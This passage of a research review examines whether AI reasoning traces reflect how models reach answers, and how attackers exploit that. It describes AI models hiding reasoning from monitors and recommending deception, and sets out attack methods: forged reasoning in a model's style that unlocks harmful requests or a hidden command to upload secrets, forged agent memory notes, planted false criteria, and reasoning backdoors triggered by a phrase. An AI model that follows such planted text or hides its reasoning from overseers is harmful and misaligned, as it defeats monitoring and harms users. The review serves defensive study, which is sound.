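Cox and colleagues conclude that models often commit to an answer before reasoning, except where the reasoning helps them reach it. The sports task fits this conclusion less well, because reasoning helped about as much there as it did in logic, yet the answers were much easier to predict. The probe may be detecting a first guess that is usually right but that the reasoning sometimes corrects. If so, being able to predict an answer doesn't necessarily mean the model has already committed to it.

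To test whether the direction affects the answer, the team pushed the activations along it while the model wrote. This changed answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. However, strong unrelated pushes also changed about half of the answers, roughly what random guessing would produce. In one case, the pushed model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gave an answer that followed from this. A reader would blame the false statement for the wrong answer, but the push had caused both. In the one reasoning model the team checked, neither kind of push changed many answers.

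*Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites 2026 work by other researchers on "reasoning theater", in which probes showed that reasoning models had settled on an answer early and kept writing reasoning anyway.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, had models state the answer before explaining it. They then looked for small changes to the question that would spoil the explanation without changing the answer. In one problem, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. With a few stray tokens added to the question, DeepSeek-R1-7B still answered 16, but its explanation gave two more balloons to a character called "Amps-bal" and reached 18. The model then wrote that the two totals didn't match. Multi-step and commonsense problems were more vulnerable to these changes than logic problems.

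The reasoning in these experiments couldn't have produced the answer, because the answer came first. The experiments therefore can't show whether reasoning written before an answer produces it, but they do show that a correct answer is weak evidence for the explanation that accompanies it.

### Correct answers with invalid steps

The same mismatch can occur when the reasoning comes first, but it is harder to detect because ordinary prose has no automatic checker. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used synthetic word problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step needs. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on valid solutions with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23.

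On problems of familiar length, correct answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces had the right format and correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, an error that a casual reader would miss.

The figure probably makes the traces look worse than they were. The checker is stricter than ordinary logic. In the paper's example, it rejects a trace for substituting one quantity for another, even though the problem states that the two are equal. A model can also reach the right answer by luck after an invalid trace, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22 and always answering zero is right about 15% of the time. The model got 58% of the hardest problems right. If nearly all its wrong answers had invalid traces too, then about 30% of invalid traces ended in a correct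 answer, only twice the rate for always answering zero.

In a second experiment, which gives clearer evidence, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces that belonged to other problems. These models never wrote a valid trace, but they answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly. They solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. The models could therefore solve short problems without relevant written steps. Puduppully and colleagues note that they measured whether traces were valid, not whether they were faithful, and an invalid trace can accompany useful internal computation.

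Large models also write invalid steps when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues studied "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", plainly illogical steps that a model presents as normal reasoning. To test whether the models recognized these errors, they asked each one to grade its own work in a new conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, found a clearly illogical step in all 13 questions where humans had confirmed such a shortcut. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But the model also reported an illogical step in 40 of the other 56 questions, so it may just report such steps too readily.

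### Steps that look important and steps that are

Even when every step is valid, a reader may not be able to tell which ones mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by rerunning the model from just before it and just after it, usually 50 times each. The importance, which they call the advantage, is

A(s, step) = Q(s, step) − V(s)

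Here s is all the text before the step, V(s) is the chance that the model reaches its original answer when continuing from s, and Q(s, step) is that chance after the step is added.

One geometry trace contained two similar expressions of doubt. The first was about a possible error in setting up the problem, and the model's chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. The second was about a possible error in the coordinates of point A. The model had found a sign error, and its chance of reaching that answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

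Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise. A model trained for this task did fairly well on traces that led to wrong answers but poorly on those that led to correct ones.

This definition of importance compares a step with what the model would otherwise have written, so a correct step that the model always writes scores zero even if the answer depends on it. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup task, most correct steps would probably score close to zero, but changing one usually redirected Qwen3 4B's answer. A defender who protected only high-advantage steps could leave the most sensitive ones exposed.

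The same problem affects a broader claim in the paper. Turning on thinking mode raised the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues infer that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But a careful person starting a long multiplication is also very likely to get it right, even though they haven't solved it yet.

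### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Hint tests cover only influences that a researcher thought to plant. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) propose a more general approach. Information from the input x can reach the answer a through the trace r or through a shortcut that bypasses it. They call a trace faithful if it meets three conditions, which the invoice example can illustrate.

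A trace is **sufficient** if it is enough to predict the answer. This means that H(a | r), the entropy (uncertainty) of the answer a given the trace r, is low. Suppose the trace includes the new account number and the rule about recent changes. A reader who sees only this might be 99% sure that the agent will flag the invoice, which leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty. If the trace includes only a plan to check the invoice carefully, the reader might be only 50% sure, which leaves 1 bit.

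A trace r is **complete** if the input x provides almost no information about the answer a beyond what r already provides, or I(x; a | r) ≈ 0. Suppose an odd phrase in the covering email makes the agent suspicious, but the trace never mentions the phrase. The agent flags the invoice 90% of the time when it can see the email, but would flag it only 20% of the time if it had to answer from the trace alone. The trace is incomplete because it doesn't account for this difference.

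A trace is **necessary** if changing it changes the answer. If the agent would flag the invoice just as often with its trace blanked out, the trace was unnecessary, even if it looks sensible. Reading a trace isn't enough to establish whether it was necessary, because that requires changing the trace and comparing the answers.

A trace can be necessary without being complete. For example, a step about the bank account could determine the verdict while the trace omits a second influence.

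The test for sufficiency has a separate model predict the answer from the trace. The other two conditions are measured in two ways. One method blocks the model's access to either the input or the trace while it answers, and measures how far the answer probabilities move. In the email example, the formula gives about 1.65 bits for the shift from 90% to 20%. The other method uses gradients to measure how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each token's internal representation, then compares the total for the input with the total for the trace.

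They tested the measures on two models given hints. When a hint changed its answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time, according to a panel of four judge models. The sufficiency measure and both gradient measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the blocking measure of necessity wrongly ranked it as less faithful. This may be because blocking the trace leaves the hint in view, so even a model that had openly reasoned from the hint can still copy it.

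The blocking measure of completeness became unreliable when a model was nearly certain of its answer, which is common in well-trained models. Jia and colleagues therefore prefer the gradient measures. Comparing two models is weak evidence for those measures, though, since random guessing would rank two models correctly half the time.

### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

The strongest defence of reading traces is that most hint tests use hints that are too easy. A model can absorb a hint such as a professor's opinion in a single pass, without writing about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests this idea with clues that take work to decipher.

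METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems with whole-number answers, along with clues to those answers. It chose problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. One of the 131 clues gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also measured how confident each model was in a clue's solution when it wrote no reasoning. For the three Anthropic hints that METR retested, that confidence was at least 99% in every model.

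METR counted a clue as needing written reasoning when the confidence was 1% or less. Among 21,272 traces with such clues, it found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and these may have been labelling errors.

That result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's examples, a model attributes a calculation to a dream but then multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7, as the clue requires. This counts as faithful because the steps are visible, and someone investigating the answer could still work out from them where it came from. Under the strict rule that the model must mention the clue, the models were unreliable even on hard clues.

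METR then tested whether a reader could detect clue use without knowing that there was a clue. It used OpenAI's o3 as the detector and gave it the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the prompt. The detector caught 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. It caught about 99% even when the clues were so easy that the models often failed to mention them. A trace can therefore help reveal that a model used a clue even if it never mentions the clue. For example, a trace is suspicious if the model fails at a problem for several pages and then gives the right number without deriving it.

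Part of this success may be specific to the set-up. The clue-users faced problems they couldn't solve, while the genuine solvers faced problems they sometimes could, so signs of failure may have revealed who was using clues. An agent that approves a bad invoice might not show such signs. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. The prompt could have made the models more open, although METR got similar results after modest attempts to make them hide their reasoning.

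Others have reached similar conclusions. Du and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues as further evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring traces as potentially far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The dispute continues, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows.

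Whether a reasoning trace reveals harmful behaviour depends mainly on whether the behaviour is hard enough that the model must write out its reasoning. METR argues that secretly planning sabotage probably requires this. A single bad judgement may not need written reasoning, because a model can decide to mislead someone, or to treat a changed bank account as harmless, without a long calculation. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) tested models in realistic scenarios where they could recommend deception, and automated raters that read the reasoning predicted the deceptive recommendations no better than chance.

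### Reasoning that models don't write down

What a model needs to write also changes as models improve. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, using two indirect measures: how well a model can solve problems without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Gains in either could make traces less informative.

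Models performed better without written reasoning as their base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and developers try to reduce it because lower perplexity generally means a more capable model. Some changes in architecture also improved performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its trace. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

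In the December post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. The post also cites reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which reuses its layers several times and so fits more computation into each pass. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers had already noticed Astra reasoning less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his co-authors had asked developers to report such changes in a 2025 paper. Pachocki is also an author of the November study.

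Given these findings, METR's reassurance becomes weaker as models improve. METR sorted its clues by what 2025 models could do without writing out their reasoning. A newer model may solve some of the hard clues without writing anything, so it would not need to show its work, just as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need to in the professor example.

### Consequences for tampering

Making a reasoning trace more faithful also makes it a better target for tampering. Jia and colleagues modified reinforcement learning so that models' answers would depend less on shortcuts from the prompt and more on the written reasoning. In a code-repair task, this made cheating more visible in the trace, but it should also make the answer more sensitive to a forged step.

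If the answer doesn't depend on the trace, editing the trace usually has less effect, but a clean trace is also little evidence of how the model reached its answer. In the made-up invoice example, planted text affected approval only through the trace. Suppose instead that the text leaves the traces unchanged, with 97% still cautious, but raises the chance of approval after a cautious trace from 1% to 30%. The agent now approves 0.97 × 0.30 + 0.03 × 0.95, or about 32% of such invoices. About 91% of those approvals follow a trace that correctly treats the new account as a warning. A reviewer who looked only for bad reasoning would pass nearly all of them, but one who compared the trace with the decision would notice the contradiction.

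A model that doesn't need its trace may still follow a false one. Cox and colleagues replaced their models' reasoning with an ellipsis, and in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed. They also replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake and implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism task, where the models gained almost nothing from reasoning, the false reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers. Some models may have been copying a stated conclusion, as in Garcia's experiments. Either way, these models would have seemed safe from tampering in a test that only removed the trace.

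A high faithfulness score also cannot show whether a step was forged, because the measures don't take into account who wrote it. The altered invoice trace could pass the tests for sufficiency and necessity, and for completeness too if nothing else influenced the decision.

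## Can outside text steer a model's reasoning without changing its task?

Language models also have trouble telling who wrote a passage, so an attacker can influence a model's reasoning without editing its reasoning trace. The attacker plants text in an email, web page or stored note that the model will read. The model may treat that text as reasoning it has already done, or it may treat it as outside information but still adopt it as the standard for its judgement. In both cases, the model keeps working on the user's task and writes the flawed reasoning steps itself.

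In the invoice example, planted text might read like the agent's own conclusion that the new account number is genuine. Or it might claim that company policy counts an account change as recent for only two days, when this change happened four days ago. The agent keeps checking invoices, as the company asked, and approves this invoice.

### How a model recognises its own reasoning

Role tags are meant to mark who wrote each part of a model's context. Ye and colleagues built role probes to test whether models rely on these tags. The probes use a model's activations to estimate which role it assigns to each token.

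Ordinary conversations are no use for training such a probe, because the tag and the style go together in them: text in a reasoning tag also sounds like reasoning. The team instead took neutral passages from web pages and wrapped each one in five different tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). The wording was the same in every copy, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. For each token t it gives a probability for every role. The probability for the reasoning role, which the team calls CoTness, is

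CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h_t)

where h_t stands for the model's activations at that token, usually in the middle layers.

They then took a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and changed only its tags:

| Tags in the conversation | Average CoTness of the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| Everything tagged as user text | 85% |

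With correct tags, the user's questions scored 3% and the model's replies 5%, so the probe could tell the roles apart. When everything was tagged as user text, the reasoning scored only 2% as user text because its style outweighed its tag. This matters for security because anyone can imitate a style, even though the provider's software controls the tags.

The same thing happened with other roles and models. Across 200 real conversations and four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, text written in the style of a user scored 76% to 88% as user text even inside tool tags. A command hidden in a web page can also reach a model as user-style text inside tool tags.

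Besides style, a plain statement that the user wrote a passage also raises its score as user text. Text scores lower as system text the further it is from the start of the context, and inserting new system tags doesn't help. Ye and colleagues suggest that this explains why long system prompts lose priority.

The 85% figure comes from one conversation and a favourable model. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) note in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, a longer account of the work, that few models separate the reasoning role as cleanly as gpt-oss-20b does. The experiment shows that style pushes the activations in the same direction as the tags, and more strongly, but it doesn't show that the information in the tags is lost.

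*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found that a different kind of probe could still distinguish instructions from data after the researchers reversed the formatting that usually goes with each, with an AUC of about 0.92 (0.5 is chance). The two findings are compatible because the researchers reversed cues such as quotation marks, not writing style. A model may hold information about where a text came from and still not act on it.

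### Forged reasoning

To test whether role confusion changes what models do, Ye and colleagues used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard safety benchmark. For each request, another model wrote a passage that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. The researchers put this passage in the user's message and tried each attack once.

They tested six OpenAI models from 2025: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. Without forged reasoning, the models complied with 0% to 4% of the requests. With it, the gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the GPT-5 models with 17% to 52%. The average was about 60%. GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2, from other developers, complied with 74% to 92%.

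A second experiment was closer to the invoice case. An agent had to summarise a Wikipedia page in which the researchers had hidden a command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. In one transcript, the user warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent noted that uploading secrets wasn't allowed, but followed the forged reasoning anyway.

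Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%), which suggests that the forgeries didn't work by persuasion. Style mattered far more. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the phrasing typical of the model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Changing just one two-word phrase lowered it by 19%.

The probes suggest why. On average, they scored the forged passages 79% as the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for its genuine reasoning. Without the style, the forgeries scored 29%. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest. However, those attempts consist of each forgery with and without the style, so much of the rise may just reflect the difference between the two versions.

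Better evidence comes from 1,000 trials with an agent. The researchers kept the planted command the same and varied the text around it, using 212 templates that made different claims about who was speaking. Success rose from 2% in the group where the command scored lowest as user text to 70% in the highest-scoring group. The score also predicted success among templates that all attributed the command to the user, so it measures more than whether the text makes that claim. This correlation doesn't show that seeming more like user text causes the command to succeed, because the same template could also make the command more persuasive.

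### Newer models

According to Ye and colleagues, the leading closed models could mostly resist forged reasoning by June 2026. Other prompt injections still worked. In a May 2026 study they cite, a set of automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues studied text in tool outputs that impersonates the user in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (October 2026). They found that models track who said what using both content (such as meaning and writing style) and structure (such as formatting and control tokens). Attacks that faked both at once were highly effective. They suggest this is why frontier models can resist many other injections but still fall for this kind.

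How newer models resist inserted reasoning may matter as much as how often they resist it. Ye and colleagues think that these models have learned to distrust reasoning-like text, including their own, rather than to recognise where it came from. For example, a model might write that a passage doesn't sound like its thinking. Attackers can get around this distrust by adjusting the style of their text until the model accepts it, and the model has to spend effort checking its genuine reasoning. The model may also act less reliably on its own conclusions, which would make its trace a poorer guide to what it will do, though this last point is an argument rather than a measured result.

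### Defences against role confusion

The drop from 61% to 10% suggests that having another model rewrite incoming text in neutral prose before the main model reads it could be a defence. But the experiment was testing what causes the attack to work, not a filter. The model that did the rewriting had produced the forgery itself and was told to remove the unusual phrasing. A real filter would have to rewrite every document without knowing which ones were forged. This would require an extra model call per document, and even if the filter did as well as the rewriting in the experiment, about one forgery in ten would still work.

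Rewriting also changes harmless text, which is a problem when the exact wording matters, as in a contract. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes a way to measure this kind of damage for prompt injection defences in general. The researchers insert a question into a document and ask the model to translate the document. The model should translate the question along with everything else. If it answers the question, the injection has worked. If it leaves the question out, the defence has made the translation incomplete.

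Another approach is to protect the role tags. With open-weight models, an attacker can sometimes type the characters of a role tag and the software will convert them into a real one. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) prevents this in the tokenizer, the component that converts text into tokens, without deleting any text. This can't stop text that imitates a role by style alone. The study also tested adding a sentence to the system message that told the model to treat the user message as data. This stopped plain-text injections on some models, but a forged conversational turn still worked on those models.

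Developers can also train models to respect source labels, but the models may learn to rely on a text's position instead. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which training models to separate roles had this result. A model that relies on position could pass tests that always put trusted text in the same place, but fail when an attacker moves text around.

Role probes could flag text whose apparent role differs from its tag. Edelman and colleagues trained probes to predict the roles in a conversation and report that these probes detect role spoofing across different settings. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports less success with a version of the earlier probes on a Qwen and a Gemma model. That version measured how much the untrusted text resembled system text, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.82. Probes also need access to a model's activations, which customers of closed models don't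 have.

### Forged notes in an agent's memory

Some agents keep notes between tasks. A note that a check is complete can save the agent from repeating it, but anyone who can write to this memory can forge such a note. Providers' encrypted reasoning blocks can also carry hidden instructions, depending on how well the provider protects them.

Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, planted notes in an agent's memory that recorded a safety step as already done, then added notes that cited the earlier ones as precedent. None of the notes contained an order. Their attacker can write to the memory, perhaps through a compromised plugin, but can't change the model or its instructions. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted safely with an empty memory and unsafely with the forged notes.

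With forged notes in its memory, an agent that handles medical records imported patient data without validating it in all 50 trials, whether it ran on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded 52% of the time against a question-answering agent and 48% against a shopping agent. Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence available to each agent. The question-answering agent had two retrieved passages and the shopping agent had three product listings, while the records agent had nothing that contradicted the notes. The comparison run used an empty memory, so the results are weak evidence of how well forged notes work among many genuine ones.

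A filter that compares each note with the majority didn't help, because the forged notes had become the majority. The team's filter, SENTINEL, checks for signs of forgery such as stock phrases, implausibly perfect records and claims about more earlier runs than the memory contains. It cut the attack's success rate to 0% for the records and shopping agents and 6% for the question-answering agent, and it rejected none of 326 genuine notes. But the team based its list of suspicious phrases on the attack's templates, and when they paraphrased the forged notes, the filter gave no significant protection.

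Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, measured how badly it fails. They tested reworded notes on similar versions of the three agents, with 300 trials per model:

| Model | Success with no defence | With SENTINEL | With an execution log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 44% | 0% |

They also found that SENTINEL blocked 33% to 50% of legitimate work, whereas the original result was no false alarms. One of their three styles of genuine note was written to resemble a forgery, which may account for much of the difference. But genuine audit notes often look like that, so a filter based on wording is inherently prone to false alarms.

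Rahman and Kim conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable because they are better at picking up what a reworded note implies. That is plausible, but they tested only three models, two of them closely related, which is too few to establish a trend. All three were already old at the time of the study.

Their own defence ignores the notes and keeps a separate log of the safety steps that actually ran. Only the software that carries out the agent's actions can write to the log. Each entry has a code that depends on the entry before it:

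m_i = HMAC_k(a_i ‖ x_i ‖ s_i ‖ m_(i−1))

- a_i is the action, for instance a validation.
- x_i is its subject, such as a particular data source.
- s_i is the step number.
- m_(i−1) is the previous entry's code.
- ‖ joins these items together.
- HMAC_k is a function that nobody can compute without the secret key k.

Changing or inserting an entry breaks the chain unless the attacker has the key. When the agent tries to skip a safety step, ordinary code checks that the chain is intact and contains that step for that subject, and runs the step if either check fails.

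The 0% in the table follows almost directly from this rule, because the code never lets the agent skip a guarded step without a matching log entry. The defence also never blocked a skip that the log supported, and each check took microseconds. The main drawback is that developers have to identify each safety step in advance, and the software has to be able to record it. In the invoice example, a log could show whether anyone had phoned the supplier, but not that changes of account are routine for this supplier, because that is a judgement rather than an event. For a quick check, such as comparing two account numbers, repeating the check every time is simpler and just as safe.

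### Changing the standard of judgement

An attacker can also let the agent do all its checks but change what counts as passing. Liu and colleagues tested this form of decision-criteria injection on five open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models had to identify spam emails, toxic comments and negative reviews, and the researchers planted text at the end of each item.

The attack presents a rule of thumb as a definition. Much spam contains links, for example, but some doesn't. If the planted text says that only emails with links count as spam, a spam email without links passes as legitimate. In the full attack, the text also included step-by-step reasoning that applied this false standard to the item and ended in the wrong verdict.

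These are the results for Gemma 3 27B. Each figure is the share of correct answers that the attack made wrong:

| Planted text | Toxic comments | Negative reviews | Spam emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| False criteria with worked reasoning | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| The same, with protective instructions in the prompt | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| False criteria only | 55% | 58% | 46% |
| An order to do something else | 100% | 100% | 100% |
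| The same, with protective instructions in the prompt | 26% | 2% | 68% |

Protective instructions helped against a direct order, but they made no difference against false criteria and weren't reliable against changed goals. Another attack, which led gradually from the original topic to a new instruction, succeeded every time against Qwen3-4B on all three tasks, whichever prompt defence was used.

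The row for false criteria alone is the most informative. In the full attack, the planted reasoning ended in a verdict, so the model might have copied it, as Garcia's models copied a wrong answer line. Without the planted reasoning, copying is presumably much less likely, yet the false criteria still made about half of the correct answers wrong. The other half of the effect comes from the forged reasoning, from copying, or from both.

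The attackers needed to know little about the data. They still succeeded on 97.9% of the real spam test when they derived their criteria from emails a model had invented. However, GPT-OSS-20B was unusually resistant on toxic comments, and Qwen3-30B on negative reviews. None of the five models tested was a frontier model.

Models were more vulnerable on the tasks they normally did well. Across the 15 combinations of model and task, the correlation between accuracy and attack success was 0.62. Altered steps in mathematics showed the opposite pattern, with models recovering best on easy problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that models get easy classifications right by using shortcuts, so an attacker only has to replace one shortcut with another. The kind of task may also matter, because redoing a sum can reveal an error, while repeating a judgement with the same false standard gives the same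 wrong result. Both explanations are only possibilities, since the correlation rests on 15 data points that are not independent.

### Why checks for a changed goal miss it

Many defences against prompt injection look for signs that the model has abandoned the user's task. To test whether false criteria produce such signs, Liu and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B extra instructions along with the spam task, such as returning its verdict in a particular format. With the false criteria present, the model followed three of the four extra instructions 98% of the time, compared with 100% without an attack. It carried out the fourth, a small additional task, 76% of the time, slightly more often than without an attack. Attacks that changed the goal lowered compliance with each instruction to 49% or less. A monitor checking whether the model was still sorting emails as instructed would therefore correctly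 report that it was during the false-criteria attack.

Training against injected instructions has a similar weakness. The researchers tested two published methods, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ separates trusted instructions from data and trains the model to follow only the instructions. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that follow the original instruction over answers that follow the injected one. False criteria with worked reasoning succeeded 47% to 59% of the time against StruQ. Against SecAlign, they succeeded 15% of the time on comments, 23% on reviews and 55% on spam.

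The paper describes these results as a blind spot in current defences. This seems fair for StruQ, since no attack with a changed goal succeeded more than 40% of the time. The evidence is mixed for SecAlign. On spam, the attack that gradually changed the topic succeeded 85% of the time, so SecAlign did worse there against a changed goal than against changed criteria. The comparison also leaves out versions of the same models without the defence training, so it is hard to say how much either method helped.

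This kind of training may fall short because a sentence about what counts as spam isn't an order, and models often need to use sentences like it. For example, someone who asks whether an expense claim complies with an attached policy wants the model to take its standard from the attachment. A model that ignored every criterion in its data couldn't do this. To resist the attack without losing this ability, the model has to identify which document has the authority to set the standard.

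One internal signal, the Focus Score, did fall on all three tasks when the researchers planted false criteria. It measures how much attention a model gives its original instruction while processing the rest of the text. The drop was smaller than for attacks that changed the goal, but large enough to separate attacked inputs from clean ones.

Models that rank search results have the same weakness. *The Ranking Blind Spot*, by Qian, Zeng and colleagues, distinguishes planted text that changes the goal of a comparison from text that changes the standard of relevance. The documents' writers are competing for the top place, so they have an obvious motive to influence the standard.

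### The tone of retrieved documents

A document's tone may affect how a model reasons. In *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer*, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave agents five retrieved documents per question and rewrote one to sound either hesitant or overconfident, while keeping its names, dates and places.

The overconfident version made agents check less. On a fact-checking task, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 16 or 17 points in each of three agent designs, for instance from 72% to 55%. The hesitant version mostly made agents waste effort. GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions that needed several documents fell by only 1 or 2 points, but it used about twice as many tokens. In a design where the agent criticises its own work, it used nearly three times as many, apparently because the doubts in the document led it to check its answer again.

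This is consistent with von Recum and colleagues' finding that reasoning models express less doubt after someone paraphrases their trace in a confident style. But the rewritten documents changed more than the tone. In the paper's example, the hesitant version of a film director's biography says the primary documentation is fragmentary, which is a claim about the evidence and is false if the documentation is sound. A careful researcher who read it would also look further. The paper's appendix refers to experiments that are not yet final, so the exact figures may change.

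The tone got past the defences that Zhou and Wang tried. A detector for injected instructions caught 99.2% of documents that openly told the agent how to reason, but none of those that only set a tone. Rewriting the documents didn't help, because the rewriting model kept the doubts as part of the content. This is a serious limitation for any defence based on neutral rewriting, since removing a passage's doubts changes its meaning, while removing the stock phrases of a model's reasoning need not.

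What did work was monitoring how the agent behaved. The monitor tracks how similar each new search is to earlier ones, how closely related the people and things in the reasoning are, and how confident the reasoning sounds. The last of these is

S = c / (c + h)

where c is the number of words that express certainty and h the number that express doubt. An agent working on a hard question also searches repeatedly, but its confidence goes up and down as it finds clues. An agent that is stuck because of a hesitant document keeps searching and stays unsure.

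The monitor's AUC was 0.94. When set to catch 95% of attacks, it wrongly flagged 6.2% of normal runs, compared with 31.5% for a judge model and 42% for counting steps. Even 6.2% may be too many where attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is under attack, the monitor raises about 62 false alarms for each attack. Zhou and Wang didn't test it against an attacker who chooses a tone the monitor is less likely to detect.

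### Fixing the criteria in advance

The obvious defence against planted criteria is to state the real ones in the system prompt and tell the model to accept no others. None of these experiments tests this directly. The spam experiments tested prompt defences that used protective instructions, reminders and repetition of the task, but these differ from giving the model a precise definition.

The closest evidence, from the medical records agent, is discouraging. The agent's safety requirements explicitly included validating the data, yet it skipped this step in every trial because forged notes marked the work as complete. A clear rule makes it harder for an attacker to redefine what the agent should check, but the attacker can still falsely claim that the agent has already checked it.

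Another advantage of a precise rule is that the model may not need to apply it. If the company tells its agent to flag "suspicious" invoices, the agent has to decide what that means, and planted text can influence the decision. If the rule is to flag any account number that changed in the past 30 days, ordinary software can compare the dates, and nothing written in the invoice will affect the result. But the rule covers only the cases the company thought of, so a fraudster who changes the account number and waits 31 days to send the invoice will get past it.

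## Can a model be trained to reason wrongly only on a hidden signal?

Researchers have trained small open models to reason wrongly only when their input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so they don't reveal this flaw, which is known as a reasoning backdoor. It is less clear how often the false reasoning produces a wrong answer. Most of the experiments also give the attacker a lot of control over the model.

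Suppose the company in the invoice example has downloaded an adapter advertised as improving checks of financial documents. The adapter does improve them, but when an invoice contains a certain phrase, it makes the agent reason that a changed bank account is routine. The fraudster who made the adapter also writes the invoice, and so can easily include the phrase. Because the phrase doesn't mention bank accounts or give an instruction, it is less conspicuous than planted text that has to influence the verdict at run time.

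### What the trigger changes

An ordinary backdoor links the trigger directly to an output. A spam filter with such a backdoor would pass any email that contained the trigger. A reasoning backdoor links the trigger to a way of reasoning, and the wrong answer follows from that reasoning. If t is the trigger, the earlier formula for a model's answer becomes

p(a | x ⊕ t) = Σ_r p(r | x ⊕ t) · p(a | x ⊕ t, r)

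An ordinary backdoor changes the last factor, so that the attacker's answer a becomes likely after any trace r. A pure reasoning backdoor changes only p(r | x ⊕ t), so that corrupt traces become likely, and the model still answers from them as usual. With the made-up invoice numbers from earlier, a trigger that raised the share of lax traces from 3% to 90% would raise the approval rate from about 4% to about 86%.

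Training makes some continuations more likely in some contexts, which is how a model learns to answer French questions in French. A model with a backdoor learns in the same way to reason differently when the input contains the trigger, so it needs no special component. If the trigger occurs by chance in one input in a million, a test with 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including it.

Truong and Le (2026) point out in *Critical-CoT* that ordinary backdoors often produce a word or label that looks out of place, which a statistical filter can catch. Corrupt reasoning steps read like any others. A reader who doubts a bare answer may also ask for the reasons, but here the model has already given reasons that support its answer.

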